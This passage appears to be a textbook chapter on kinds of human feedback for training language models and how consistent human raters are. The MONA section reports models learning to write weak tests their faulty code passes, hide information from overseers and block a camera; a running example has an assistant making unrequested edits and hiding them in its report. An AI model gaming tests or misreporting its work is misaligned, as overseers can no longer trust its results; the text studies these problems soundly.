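A rater can score several aspects of a response. NVIDIA has published a series of datasets of such scores. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) argued that ordinary preference data does not show what makes a response helpful, so a model can learn to favour long responses that aren't helpful. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model predicts all five scores, and training reduces the squared difference between its predictions and the raters' scores.

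Unlike a comparison, a helpfulness score of 1 out of 4 shows that a repair isn't good enough to send to a customer. But good scores are expensive. At least three people rated every response in HelpSteer2, with two more called in when the first three disagreed badly, and NVIDIA and its contractor ended up discarding about half of all the ratings. (A later section compares how consistently people give ratings and comparisons.)

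The five scores also overlap. Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so a rater's correctness score nearly determined the helpfulness score. Most responses were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so the coherence score did little to tell them apart. Verbosity had the weakest correlation with helpfulness, at 0.06. Wang and colleagues think scoring verbosity separately helps a reward model avoid confusing length with quality.

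*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the extra scores help by comparing reward models trained on the same responses. The models were tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model trained on all five scores got 92.4%, and one trained on helpfulness alone got 93.0%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the four extra scores improved the ranking.

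The same raters had also compared the responses in pairs and marked whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. A reward model trained only on which response won scored 91.5%. Counting a "better" pair twice and a "much better" pair three times raised this to 92.7%, and starting from the helpfulness model raised it again to 93.7%. Scores and comparisons seem to complement each other, since raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

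Separate scores may be more useful for serving people who want different things. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the five HelpSteer2 scores to define a range of target preferences and tests how well a model can be steered towards each. People who want short, simple answers and people who want long, detailed ones can then have different targets without new ratings. But the list of qualities is still fixed in advance. HelpSteer2 has no score for leaving unrelated files alone, so a rater would have to give Assistant B a lower helpfulness score, which wouldn't record the reason.

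### Marking the part that went wrong

A low score for correctness doesn't show which sentence in a long answer is false. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to highlight the faulty passages in answers to factual questions and label what was wrong with them. They trained one reward model for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, another for factual errors and a third for missing information. During reinforcement learning, the first two rewarded the policy at the end of each sentence or shorter segment, while the third scored the whole answer because completeness can't be judged from a part.

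Feedback on specific parts of an answer makes it easier to assign credit. If an answer has nine sound sentences and one with an invented date, a single low score lowers the probability of all ten. Training then requires many other answers to isolate the date as the problem, whereas a penalty on that sentence identifies it at once. Wu and colleagues found that their method produced better answers than training on overall preferences. They could also change the model's behaviour by reweighting the three rewards. A larger weight on relevance, for instance, led to shorter answers. Raters have to read closely to place the marks, though, and Lambert describes such feedback as a richer signal that is more complicated to collect.

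A language model can help identify, from a short comment, which parts of a robot's behavior a person liked or disliked. In *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024), a person compares two clips of a robot moving among people and can add a written reason. The language model matches the reason to a list of features and records whether the person liked the behavior and whether the feature's value was high or low. A program then finds the stretch of the preferred clip where that feature was highest or lowest. Besides fitting the comparison, training raises the predicted reward on stretches the person liked and lowers it on stretches they disliked.

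One comment in the paper praised a robot because it "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace." The list of features contained distance to the goal, distance to humans, and speed. The language model recorded that the person liked the large distance to humans and the low speed, but it left out the wall, which was not on the list. The search can also wrongly choose the slowest stretch of the clip when the person meant a different moment.

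### Critiques and edits

A written critique can mention the wall, the eleven files, or anything else the rater notices, but it is hard to turn into a training signal because reinforcement learning requires a number. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer and colleagues (2022) avoided converting critiques into numbers. They gave a language model its own summary and a person's critique of it, had it write several revisions, and kept the one that best matched the critique. They then trained the model to produce that revision directly from the original text. With 100 critiques, they brought GPT-3 to roughly the level of human summary writers. OpenAI's summarisation project had used nearly 65,000 comparisons, although a critique takes longer to write than a comparison takes to make, and the two projects differed in many other ways.

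Training a reward model on written justifications does not always improve it. The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference had to justify their choices in writing, and Wang and colleagues trained some reward models to write a justification before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1% on RewardBench. Models trained on the same data to name the better response without a justification scored 90.0%, and both kinds did worse than the models that output a score. Justifications written after a choice may be a poor guide to making it. Training may also have put too much weight on imitating the raters' prose and too little on predicting their choices.

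*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent experiment with critiques, and used more than 7,000 raters in over 80 countries. Each critique was 2 to 10 sentences long and began with a verdict on how helpful the response was. Three to five people wrote critiques of each response, and the researchers kept the three whose verdicts agreed most closely. A separate group then edited the responses to address the critiques. Raters who reviewed code needed a relevant degree or experience in software engineering. They wrote longer critiques than the other raters, probably because they could point to concrete faults in the code.

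NVIDIA trained one model to write critiques and another to edit responses, both at first by imitating people. The editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critique described a clear fault. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because human editors leave most of a response alone, so a model can predict most of an edit by copying. They trained a reward model to prefer good edits to bad or missing ones, and using it in reinforcement learning eliminated the copying. The bad edits came from human editors who ignored the critiques and made the changes they personally thought were needed, a common problem early in the project. These edits also tended to shorten the response, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it.

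The critiques seemed to help on hard prompts but not on easier ones. Without reinforcement learning, the critic and editor together scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. An editor trained without critiques scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited responses at 85.0. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so these differences are suggestive at best. On AlpacaEval, which has simpler prompts, the editor trained without critiques scored higher, at 67.4 to 64.4.

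Generating many responses and critiques and keeping the best result raised the Arena Hard score to 92.7. The improvement was more modest in a small human evaluation with 44 usable prompts. Raters preferred the edited response on 16 prompts and the original on 7, and rated the two about the same on the other 21.

In that setup, the critiques improve an answer while the user waits but don't change the model that wrote it. To build the improvement into a model, Wang and colleagues trained three models on the system's final answers. One of them, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. Much of that gain may have come from imitating a stronger model, because the first drafts came from a version of Llama that already scored 85.0. That stronger model reached 88.4 after training on the edited answers, and its gain of 3.4 points is a better estimate of what the critiques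 and the selection added.

### Judging each step of a solution

A long solution to a math problem can reach the right answer by accident. A model might add 30 days where it should have added 31, cancel that error by miscounting by one in the next line, and still give the correct due date. A check on the final answer would reward both mistakes. Outcome supervision means judging the final answer, and process supervision means judging each step.

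*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two. On school-level problems, both approaches produced similar numbers of wrong final answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But getting correct reasoning steps required either people's judgments of the steps or a reward model that imitated those judgments. Among solutions with correct final answers, the best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from a previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

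In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on harder competition problems. Raters marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The reward model learned to predict the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. Three steps with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 give 0.56, so one doubtful step can lower the whole score substantially. Out of many attempted solutions to each problem, the one this model scored highest was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues used the model only to select solutions, not to train a policy, so they did not test whether step rewards improve reinforcement learning.

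Evidence since then has been mixed. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a strong reasoning model mainly on verifiable rewards for final answers, and listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether a given step was correct, and the policy learned to exploit the reward model. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, examined a common shortcut that labels a step as good if a model can often reach the right answer from there. Because models sometimes recover from a wrong step, this method can label wrong steps as good. Labels from people or from an AI judge produced reward models that were better at finding errors. Paying people to label steps still seems worthwhile when the reasoning itself has to be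 right, but the case for it is weak when only the answer matters and a program can check it.

### Approving an action in place of rewarding its outcome

Rewards for outcomes can also teach an agent to prepare a cheat several steps in advance. Suppose a coding agent writes tests for the invoicing repair, then writes the code, and earns 1 point if the code passes those tests. If it passes 100% of the time with weak tests and 60% of the time with strict ones, weak tests earn an extra 0.4 points on average, which ordinary reinforcement learning credits to the earlier decision to write them.

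Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for breaking this link in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how promising it looks, and later outcomes don't change what it earns. An overseer who reads the tests might give 0.9 to the strict ones and 0.2 to the weak ones. The agent then has no reason to choose the weak tests, whatever happens when the code runs. The approval is "non-myopic" because the overseer considers the future. TAMER also left judging long-term effects to a human in 2009, though mainly to learn faster.

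In one of the paper's experiments, which closely resembles this example, a language model writes tests and then code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that its faulty code could pass, and MONA did not. The other two experiments involved a model that could hide information in text it passed to itself, and a simulated robot that could block a camera. In all three, a program or another model stood in for the human overseer, so the experiments test how MONA assigns credit, not whether people are good at giving approval.

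MONA gives up some performance in return. If an unusual action leads to an excellent result that the overseer could not foresee, an agent trained with MONA won't learn to repeat the action. The method also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step. An overseer who mistakes Assistant B's rewriting for useful tidying will approve it, and the agent will do more of it.

### When to ask and when to keep working

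So far the judgments have mostly concerned the quality of an agent's work, but users also care about how an agent behaves towards them. The invoicing request doesn't mention invoices that have already gone out with the wrong date. An assistant could correct and resend them, ignore them, or ask the user what to do. Asking is probably right here, but an assistant that also asked about every variable name would soon annoy the user.

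In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) discuss the same trade-off for a personal assistant with access to someone's calendar. Moving a routine appointment without permission may be fine, while cancelling an important meeting may not be. Requests for approval don't help much if the person lacks the time or context to judge them. Mirsky and colleagues also argue that an agent shouldn't treat all corrections alike, because a complaint might be about one action, a misunderstood goal, a lasting preference, or the limits of what the assistant may do alone.

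Training for this kind of conduct has to consider more than the next reply, since a question delays the work and helps only later. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates how the conversation would continue after each candidate reply, with a second language model playing the user for several more turns. The program then scores the conversation on how well the task went, how much text the user had to deal with, and how interactive it was. The candidate's reward is the average score over several simulated continuations, so a good question can receive a higher reward than a hasty answer.

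On writing, programming and mathematics tasks, CollabLLM scored 18.5% higher than the comparison methods on task performance and 46.3% higher on interactivity, which a language model judged. In a study with 201 people, it raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. The time saving is the more persuasive result, because a model that merely asked more questions would probably slow people down.

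*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that use tools, on software engineering and research tasks. The agent starts from a vague request and can question a simulated user. Its reward combines completing the task, asking useful questions that are easy to answer, and respecting the user's preferences about how to interact, such as keeping questions short. The trained agents scored on average 21.6 points higher than GPT-5 across these measures. Unlike GPT-5, they had been trained with the same kind of simulated users that were used in the test, so the gap probably overstates their advantage with real people. Simulated users also don't get bored or irritated by too many questions, as a person might, unless the designers build that in.

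### Treating every signal as a choice

With so many kinds of feedback, it would help to have one rule for learning from all of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer one in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, where each option stands for some behaviour by the agent. A person who switches off a robot chose "stop now" over "carry on". Someone who pushes a robot arm aside chose that push over all the other pushes they could have made, including none. The probability of choosing option c is:

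P(c) = exp(k · r(c)) / sum of exp(k · r(c′)) over all options c′

Here r(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and k measures how reliably the person picks better options. With two responses as the options and k = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. A learner starts with several hypotheses about what the person values and shifts probability towards those that make the observed choice more likely.

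The invoicing job shows why it matters which signal the learner gets. Suppose the learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses about the maintainer. Either she gives 2 points for leaving unrelated files alone and doesn't care about the report, or she gives 2 points for an accurate report and doesn't care about the files. She then chooses A over B. Because A is better on both counts, she had an 88% chance of choosing it under either hypothesis, so the learner's belief stays at 50–50.

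Now suppose she sees only B and may make one correction. She can restore the unrelated files, rewrite the report, or leave everything as it is. She restores the files. With k = 1, this choice has a probability of e²/(e² + 2), or 79%, under the first hypothesis and 1/(e² + 2), or 11%, under the second. The learner should now be 88% confident that she cares about the files. Votes between A and B could not have distinguished the two hypotheses, however many she cast.

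The conclusion depends on which options she had. If she never read the report, she wasn't considering rewriting it and was choosing only between restoring the files and leaving them alone. Her choice then had a probability of 88% under one hypothesis and 50% under the other, so the learner's confidence should be only 64%. A developer who assumes that she read everything will draw too strong a conclusion. People can also make only the corrections they can think of and carry out. The maintainer can't edit B into a neater solution that has never occurred to her, but she might recognise one immediately if she saw it in a comparison.

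The formula also assumes that people choose according to the reward of the resulting behaviour. In the dog experiment, the same step earned praise or punishment depending on what the dog had done before, so a learner would have to include that history when it describes the options. Knox's delivery-van study raises a similar problem, because people seemed to judge decisions more than they added up rewards. A common formula lets a learner combine different signals, but someone still has to work out what each signal means.

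| Signal | What it adds | Effort for the person | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two responses is better | Read or watch both | Gives no reason and no absolute standard |
| Live approval or disapproval | Which recent action was good or bad | Very little per signal, but constant attention | Standards shift with the agent's skill, and silence is ambiguous |
| Scores on separate qualities | How good a response is on each listed quality | Several judgments per response, usually by several raters | Scores overlap, and the list may omit what matters |
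| Marks on passages | Where an error is and what kind it is | Close reading of the whole response | Slow to collect, and awkward for faults of omission |
| Written critique | Any fault the rater can describe | A few sentences, often after checking facts | Hard to convert into a reward |
| Edit or correction | What the person would change first | Often more work than a critique | Editors may follow their own taste or miss other faults |
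| Judgment of each step | Where the reasoning first fails | Expert reading, line by line | Steps are hard to define outside mathematics |
| Approval of an action in place of its outcome | Whether an action looks wise before its results are known | Enough understanding to foresee consequences | Discourages good actions that the overseer can't appreciate |
| Feedback on conduct | When to ask, interrupt or carry on | Taking part in a whole conversation | Current training relies mostly on simulated users |

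## How consistent are human judgments?

Asking the hundred raters again a week later would help show whether their 73–27 vote for repair A came from individual uncertainty or from two groups with firm preferences. If each person chooses A with 73% probability, someone asked twice gives the same answer only about 60% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If the raters have firm preferences, everyone gives the same answer both times. Comparing raters with one another can't distinguish these cases, because two raters picked at random agree about 60% of the time in both.

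Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. Test–retest consistency is how often one rater gives the same judgment when shown the item again. Two raters may disagree because of carelessness, vague instructions or a real difference in taste, but a difference in taste between people can't explain why one rater reverses their own judgment of the same item.

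### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement overstates consistency, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 75% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. Chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common. If two people screen replies for harm and each calls 90% of them harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Raw agreement of 85% would then give a κ of only about 0.17. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted κ, which counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

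OpenAI and Anthropic published figures for how often people's judgments agreed in their early projects. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues compared contractors' choices between summaries with their own, and Ouyang and colleagues checked how often InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared the judgments of Anthropic's crowdworkers with those of its researchers. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged 720 items from Anthropic's data. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much human feedback doesn't reflect real preferences, looked for people who had contradicted themselves in two public datasets.

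| Study | Task | Whose judgments | Raw agreement | κ (≈ assumes 50% by chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% | ≈ 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Better of two summaries | Contractors with researchers | 77% | ≈ 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking answers to a prompt | Contractors who supplied training data, with each other | 73% | ≈ 0.45 |
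| Ouyang and colleagues | Ranking answers to a prompt | Contractors who supplied none, with each other | 77% | ≈ 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Better of two chatbot replies | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% | ≈ 0.26 |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Better of two chatbot replies, or neither | Students with each other | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | The same choice, made directly and through scores | Each student with themselves | 60% | 0.50 (weighted) |
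| Ghafouri and colleagues | Harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning | Each rater with themselves | 71% within 15 points out of 100 | not reported |

These figures come from different tasks, so they don't show whose raters were best. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could choose "no preference", which gave them an extra way to disagree. They chose opposite replies in only 19% of cases. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness for themselves, without strict definitions, which probably lowered their agreement with the researchers.

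The same agreement rate can also reflect different levels of accuracy. If every pair of summaries has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes, 73% agreement means that each rater is right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). But raters would also agree 73% of the time if they made no mistakes and their tastes split 84 to 16 on each pair.

### Scores against comparisons

Developers usually collect comparisons because they think people compare more reliably than they score. Christiano and colleagues found this with clips of simulated robots and games. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested it on chatbot replies. Each student scored single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, saw the same replies in pairs and chose the better one or neither. Two students judged every item. The researchers then turned each pair of scores into a choice, so that a 4 beat a 3 and equal scores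 meant no preference.

The students were hardly more consistent when they compared replies directly than when they scored them. They agreed on 59% of direct choices and 54% of choices derived from scores, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40 and 0.38 respectively. When the researchers used the full scales, including how much better the preferred reply was, κ was 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for scores.

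The two formats also produced different answers from the same person. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own scores 60% of the time, about as often as it matched another student's direct choice. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one format, and outright reversals made up 12%. Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty comes more from the format than from the items. They may be right, but with only two raters per item, one careless answer can make an easy item look contentious.

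*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found an even larger gap between the formats. Preferences inferred from scores disagreed with direct comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI raters. Some of this disagreement probably came from ties, since two replies can easily get the same score on a seven-point scale. People also seemed to weigh different qualities in each format, scoring dense replies higher but favouring accuracy when they compared two replies directly.

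The format affected evaluation too. Bansal and colleagues found that models trained on comparisons beat models trained on scores in tests that used comparisons, but not in tests that used scores. A developer who trains and tests with the same format could therefore see an improvement that would not appear in tests with the other format.

### When people contradict themselves

Survey researchers encountered inconsistent answers long before anyone trained a chatbot. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that looked random. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, so the wording of the question can change the answer. For example, more people choose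 a treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same treatment is described as having a 10% death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these findings to preference data and divide raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference to report. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or a rater misunderstanding it. A genuine preference is a real attitude that tends to stay the same over time and under different wordings, though the person may not have fully made up their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and repairing tasks that produce artefacts.

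Evidence on consistency comes from PRISM, in which people from many countries scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. A program found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores. By this standard, 20% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

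Many of those differences may have been justified. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, and different replies can deserve different scores. PluriHarms never showed anyone the same prompt twice, and some of the paired prompts differed in ways that should affect a harm rating.

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases where the prompt, reply and model were identical. This left 44 contradictions, whose scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In one constructed preference, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could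 seem either balanced or evasive. In one artefact, the chatbot only repeated the user's question and received scores of 47 and 1.

These 44 cases show that people can contradict themselves badly, but not how often they do. The researchers selected them because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of these contradictions, not of all ratings. The classification is also partly circular. The researchers judged which kinds of content anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about, decided that greetings were not among them, and then classified every contradiction about a greeting as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently, and that they can't observe what a rater was thinking.

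PluriHarms provides a better test of how wording affects ratings, since it includes the cases where people were consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they thought deserved equal harm ratings. Of 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% were within 15 points, 12.5% differed by 16 to 30, and 16.7% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. In four other pairs, one prompt seemed clearly worse, such as the more graphic of two stories about children abusing a cat. People rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. These rates may not apply to other material, because there were only seven pairs and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or worse.

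### Changing the majority's verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each PluriHarms prompt and took a majority vote, counting a score above 50 as harmful. They compared votes from all the raters with votes from only the more consistent half. They report in an appendix that 17 prompts changed label but don't give the total, so readers can't check the percentage.

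The simulation measured consistency differently, without repeated or reworded prompts. For each person, the researchers divided the spread of ratings across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the spread across random selections of prompts that the person had rated. A lower ratio counted as more consistent. But prompts on the same theme aren't equally harmful. A question about how a school records grades and a request for pupils' personal details both concern privacy. A rater who gives them 10 and 80 has a wider spread on that theme than one who gives both 80, but may be more discerning.

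The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. The paper's abstract presents this gap between the two halves as the shift that filtering causes, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. A developer who filtered raters this way would still probably get a stricter model. The result doesn't establish that the stricter raters are better judges, and the researchers say that nobody has yet tested whether the filtering improves a reward model.

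Inattention might explain many of the contradictions, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues report that contradictions persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that they varied with the content and the wording. However, someone can pass an attention check and still give no thought to scoring a greeting. (A later section covers fatigue and the design of rating tasks.) The researchers accept that human feedback may matter less as developers rely more on verifiable rewards, but they note that people's judgments still shape what counts as acceptable or safe.

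Basic consistency checks are cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000. Repeats can't catch a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently. Two raters could each repeat their own answers perfectly but disagree with each other because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

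### Why estimates of label noise differ

Researchers often call unreliable judgments "label noise", by analogy with a faulty measuring instrument. Estimates of the noise in preference data range from about 1% to nearly 50%. Datasets differ in quality, but estimates also vary widely for a single dataset because the methods count different things as errors.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked Anthropic's data against eight high-scoring reward models. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

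| Source | Dataset | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | Anthropic's conversations | None of eight reward models agrees with the label | 7% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 of Anthropic's conversations | Two new raters choose opposite replies | 19% |
| Yeh and colleagues | Anthropic's conversations | At most three of eight reward models agree with the label | 26% |
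| Pan and colleagues | Anthropic's conversations | Cleanlab flags the label | 39% |
| Pan and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF, rated for severity of harm | Cleanlab flags the label | 1.4% |
| Pan and colleagues | SHP, a set of human preferences | Cleanlab flags the label | 48% |

The reward models and the classifier can also be wrong, so their disagreement with a rater doesn't prove that the rater made a mistake. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 comparisons. These reviewers could choose one of the replies or answer "both are good" or "both are bad". The researchers looked closely at cases where all eight reward models and at least two of the three reviewers rejected the original label. In 64% of these cases, the original rater had made a clear mistake. For example, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the rater chose a reply that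 suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking.

Plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of the cases where the three people disagreed. Most of the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria, or different standards for how good a reply had to be, so counting these disagreements as noise treats differences of opinion as mistakes. For example, a shopping trip and a visit to the zoo are both reasonable suggestions for a tourist, and which is better depends on the tourist.

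Pan and colleagues' figure of 39% may partly reflect how they prepared the data. Their method judges single replies, and they list 321,600 samples from Anthropic's dataset, nearly twice the number of conversations. They probably split each comparison into a "good" reply and a "bad" one, as in the KTO experiments. If so, Cleanlab could flag a good reply that was labeled "bad" only because it lost to a better one, even though the rater chose correctly.

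A low estimate doesn't prove the data is good either. Cleanlab flags labels that are hard to predict from the rest of the dataset. If every rater preferred longer replies regardless of content, the labels would be easy to predict and Cleanlab would flag few of them. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier paper for its claim that 20–40% of preference pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent. That wording covers both mistakes and disagreements that may have no right answer.

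### When more raters help

Individual errors can cancel out in a large dataset if they are independent. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of choosing the right answer. All three are right 34.3% of the time, and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five raters, this rises to 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as more raters are added.

Adding raters doesn't cancel out errors that they all share. Suppose a fifth of the coding assistant's reports hide unrequested edits so well that they mislead every rater, and each rater is right 87.5% of the time on the others, or 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is right about 77% of the time, almost as good as before, but adding more raters can never raise this above 80%. They would all still be wrong about the misleading reports, and their agreement would make the wrong answers look more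 certain.

PluriHarms contains an example of each kind of error, in two pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In the first pair, 22% of raters gave two questions about finding weaknesses in software scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences nearly canceled out in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two requests about the nuclear reactor, 24% of raters gave scores that far apart, and the averages also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. If the reactor requests really are equivalent, recruiting more people like these raters wouldn't close that 15-point gap.

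### Training on unreliable labels

The simplest remedy is to delete suspicious labels before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, using DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on each cleaned dataset. One method deleted every comparison whose label contradicted the scores from most of six reward models. It raised the average score of the trained model's replies on all four datasets, including from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's data and from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2.

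Reversing the disputed labels instead of deleting them lowered the HelpSteer2 score to 5.46, and deleting the labels that GPT-4o disputed lowered it to 5.66. A reward model also calculated these scores, so the method that cleaned data with reward models may have had an advantage. However, 75% of the time, GPT-4o also judged that method's HelpSteer2 model at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data.

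A gentler approach keeps every label but gives some less influence. RE-PO (robust enhanced policy optimisation) does this by estimating each rater's reliability while training the policy. Cao and colleagues assume that every comparison has a true answer, which a rater reports correctly with probability η, the rater's reliability. They start every rater's η at 0.9.

At each step, the program works out how likely the rater's choice is under the policy's current scores. With DPO, this probability, p, is the logistic function of the implied gap between the two responses. The program combines it with the rater's reliability to estimate the probability that the label is correct:

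w = p·η / [p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η)]

Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses A. If the policy has no opinion, p is 0.5 and w is 0.9. If the policy gives A only a 20% chance of being better, w falls to 0.69, and at 5% it falls to 0.32. The program then trains the policy with a loss that counts the label partly as a vote for A and partly as a vote for B:

−w·ln p − (1 − w)·ln(1 − p)

The push towards the rater's choice is proportional to w − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary DPO. At p = 0.5, this factor is 0.4 instead of 0.5, and at p = 0.05 it is 0.27 instead of 0.95. The labels to which the policy assigns the lowest probability lose the most influence, which protects the policy from the rater's mistakes but also slows its learning when the rater is right.

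Finally, the program moves the rater's reliability towards the average w of their labels. If the three cases above were all of that rater's labels, the average would be 0.64. Because one batch is a small sample, the program moves the reliability only a tenth of the way, from 0.9 to 0.87. It then repeats the process with the updated policy and reliabilities.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO with four training methods on two models. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares replies with reference answers, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5%. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, raised it to 29.7%, though smoothing did better than RE-PO in some other combinations of model and training method. RE-PO's gain was much smaller when the reliabilities started at 0.99 or 0.55 instead of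 0.9, with a win rate of about 31%.

The datasets in these main tests didn't identify individual raters, so RE-PO treated all the labels as one person's. A more relevant test used MultiPref, which has 227 identifiable raters, and RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama 3. The researchers also added random errors to labels and found that RE-PO's estimates closely tracked the true reliabilities. Random errors are the easiest kind for such a method to detect, and the experiment didn't test errors that many raters share.

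Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that better noise models of this kind could deal with raters' contradictions. They answer that a single noise model blurs the difference between a response that contains no information and one that depends on the wording. RE-PO has this limitation because it gives each rater one reliability value for everything, though someone may judge code well and know nothing about reactors. In Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms, the prompts' theme accounted for over four times as much of the variation in their consistency measure as the rater's identity did. Raters' age, education and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

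In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues combine reliability estimates with extra weight for comparisons on which raters agree. They report better results than widely used methods, but their approach also assumes a true preference behind the disagreement.

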